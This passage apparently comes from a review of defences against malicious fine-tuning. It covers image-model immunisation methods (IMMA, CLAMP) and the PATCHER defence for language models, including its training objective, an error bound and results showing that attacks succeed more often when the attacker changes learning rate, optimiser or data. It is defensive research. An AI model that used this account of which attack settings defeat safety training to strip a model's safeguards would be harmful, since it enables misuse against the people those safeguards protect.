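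The results for one model show why the first figures had looked so good. Under the ordinary attack, its SGR was 79.55 and its harmful rate was 1.24%, so the original model without CLAMP must have reached only about 6%. The attack had barely worked on either model, and a difference of about five percentage points was enough to produce a score near 80. CLAMP made no useful difference with the altered data, where the original reached 57.8% and the immunised model 59.8%, for an SGR of −3.61.

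### Defenders who anticipate the change

Li and colleagues tried twice to immunise the model against the new attack as well. They first trained IMMA with five differently worded captions instead of one. The attacker's captions still lowered the SGR for every artist, in Kinkade's case from 15.23 to 4.41. This was limited preparation, however, because all five of the defender's captions contained the artist's name, while the attacker's described the style without it.

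The defender's second attempt matched the attack more closely. The attacker tripled the learning rate, and the defender simulated attacks at the same rate. For Kinkade's style, CLAMP's SGR was 11.70, compared with 19.38 without preparation. Preparing for the higher rate lowered CLAMP's score for all five artists and IMMA's for three.

Li and colleagues attribute the failures they found mainly to overfitting, where a defence learns to stop the simulated attacker and little else. The captions fit that explanation well, but the learning-rate result fits it less well, because a defence that had only overfitted should improve when its simulated attacker matches the real one. Larger steps may simply be harder for these methods to defend against.

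### Longer simulated attacks

Simulated attacks can also differ from real ones in length. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) introduced PATCHER in June, a defence for language models that simulates several hundred steps of full fine-tuning. Its criterion is behavioural:

minimise the attack success rate after fine-tuning, subject to average usefulness ≥ u.

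The attack success rate is the percentage of harmful test requests that the attacked model fulfils completely, according to a judge model. The criterion sets a minimum usefulness u but no maximum harm φ, so it can rank defences but can't establish whether one is good enough.

Simulating a long attack before every update would take too much computation. PATCHER therefore runs one attack of 300 steps, records the total change δ in the parameters and reuses it for the next 1,000 defence steps. During those steps it minimises

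½L(θ + δ) + ½L(θ),

where L is the loss on safe answers to harmful requests. The model thus learns to answer safely both as released and after the simulated attack. PATCHER repeats the cycle 15 times, which takes a little over twice as long as ordinary safety training.

The argument for long simulations rests on an upper bound for the relative error in the defender's gradient. For a small learning rate η, the bound is approximately

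η × [ M₋T_test + M₊G(T_test − T_train) ].

T_test and T_train are the lengths of the real and simulated attacks, M₋ and M₊ limit how fast the slopes of the harmful and safe losses can change, and G limits the ratio between those slopes. Lengthening the simulation shrinks the second term, but the first remains even if the lengths match. With η at 10⁻⁵ and 2,000 real steps, the first term is 0.02M₋. The guarantee that a defence step helps requires an error below 1, so it no longer holds once M₋ exceeds 50. Cohen and colleagues measured curvatures far above 50 in small networks. The bound also assumes plain gradient descent and an attacker who uses the defender's data, so it is more useful for understanding the design than for predicting the outcome.

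The main test was a 2,000-step attack on a Qwen model of 1.5 billion parameters, using 200 harmful examples mixed into 800 mathematics problems. Simulating 50 attack steps during training gave little protection, but protection improved quickly up to 300 steps and then levelled off. With 300 simulated steps, the attack's success rate on three sets of harmful requests was between 18% and 27%, compared with 39% to 59% after ordinary safety training. A defence can therefore help against attacks several times longer than those simulated in its training.

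PATCHER did better with every judge, but the size of the improvement depended on the judge. By the main judge's scores, PATCHER lowered the average success rate by 59%. When four other judge models scored the same experiment, the reduction was only 22% to 27%, mostly because they labelled far fewer of the answers from the model with ordinary safety training as harmful.

The protection also weakened when the attacker changed the learning rate. The table shows the average success rate across the three sets, as scored by the main judge.

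| Attacker's learning rate | Ordinary safety training | PATCHER |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 51.1% | 20.9% |
| 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 57.3% | 44.7% |
| 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 79.9% | 64.4% |
| 10⁻⁴ | 70.2% | 59.1% |

PATCHER's simulated attacks all used a learning rate of 10⁻⁵. With φ at 30%, the model withstands 2,000 steps at that rate but fails at every other rate tested. The attack success rate fell to 4.0% when the optimiser was changed to Muon and rose to 44.9% with RMSProp. With a different set of harmful training examples, PATCHER had almost no advantage on one of the three test sets (71.4% compared with 76.1%).

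The researchers suggest adding simulated attackers with other learning rates and optimisers. TAR already simulates attackers with several learning rates, though for only 64 steps at a time, and it did not withstand the search in TamperBench.
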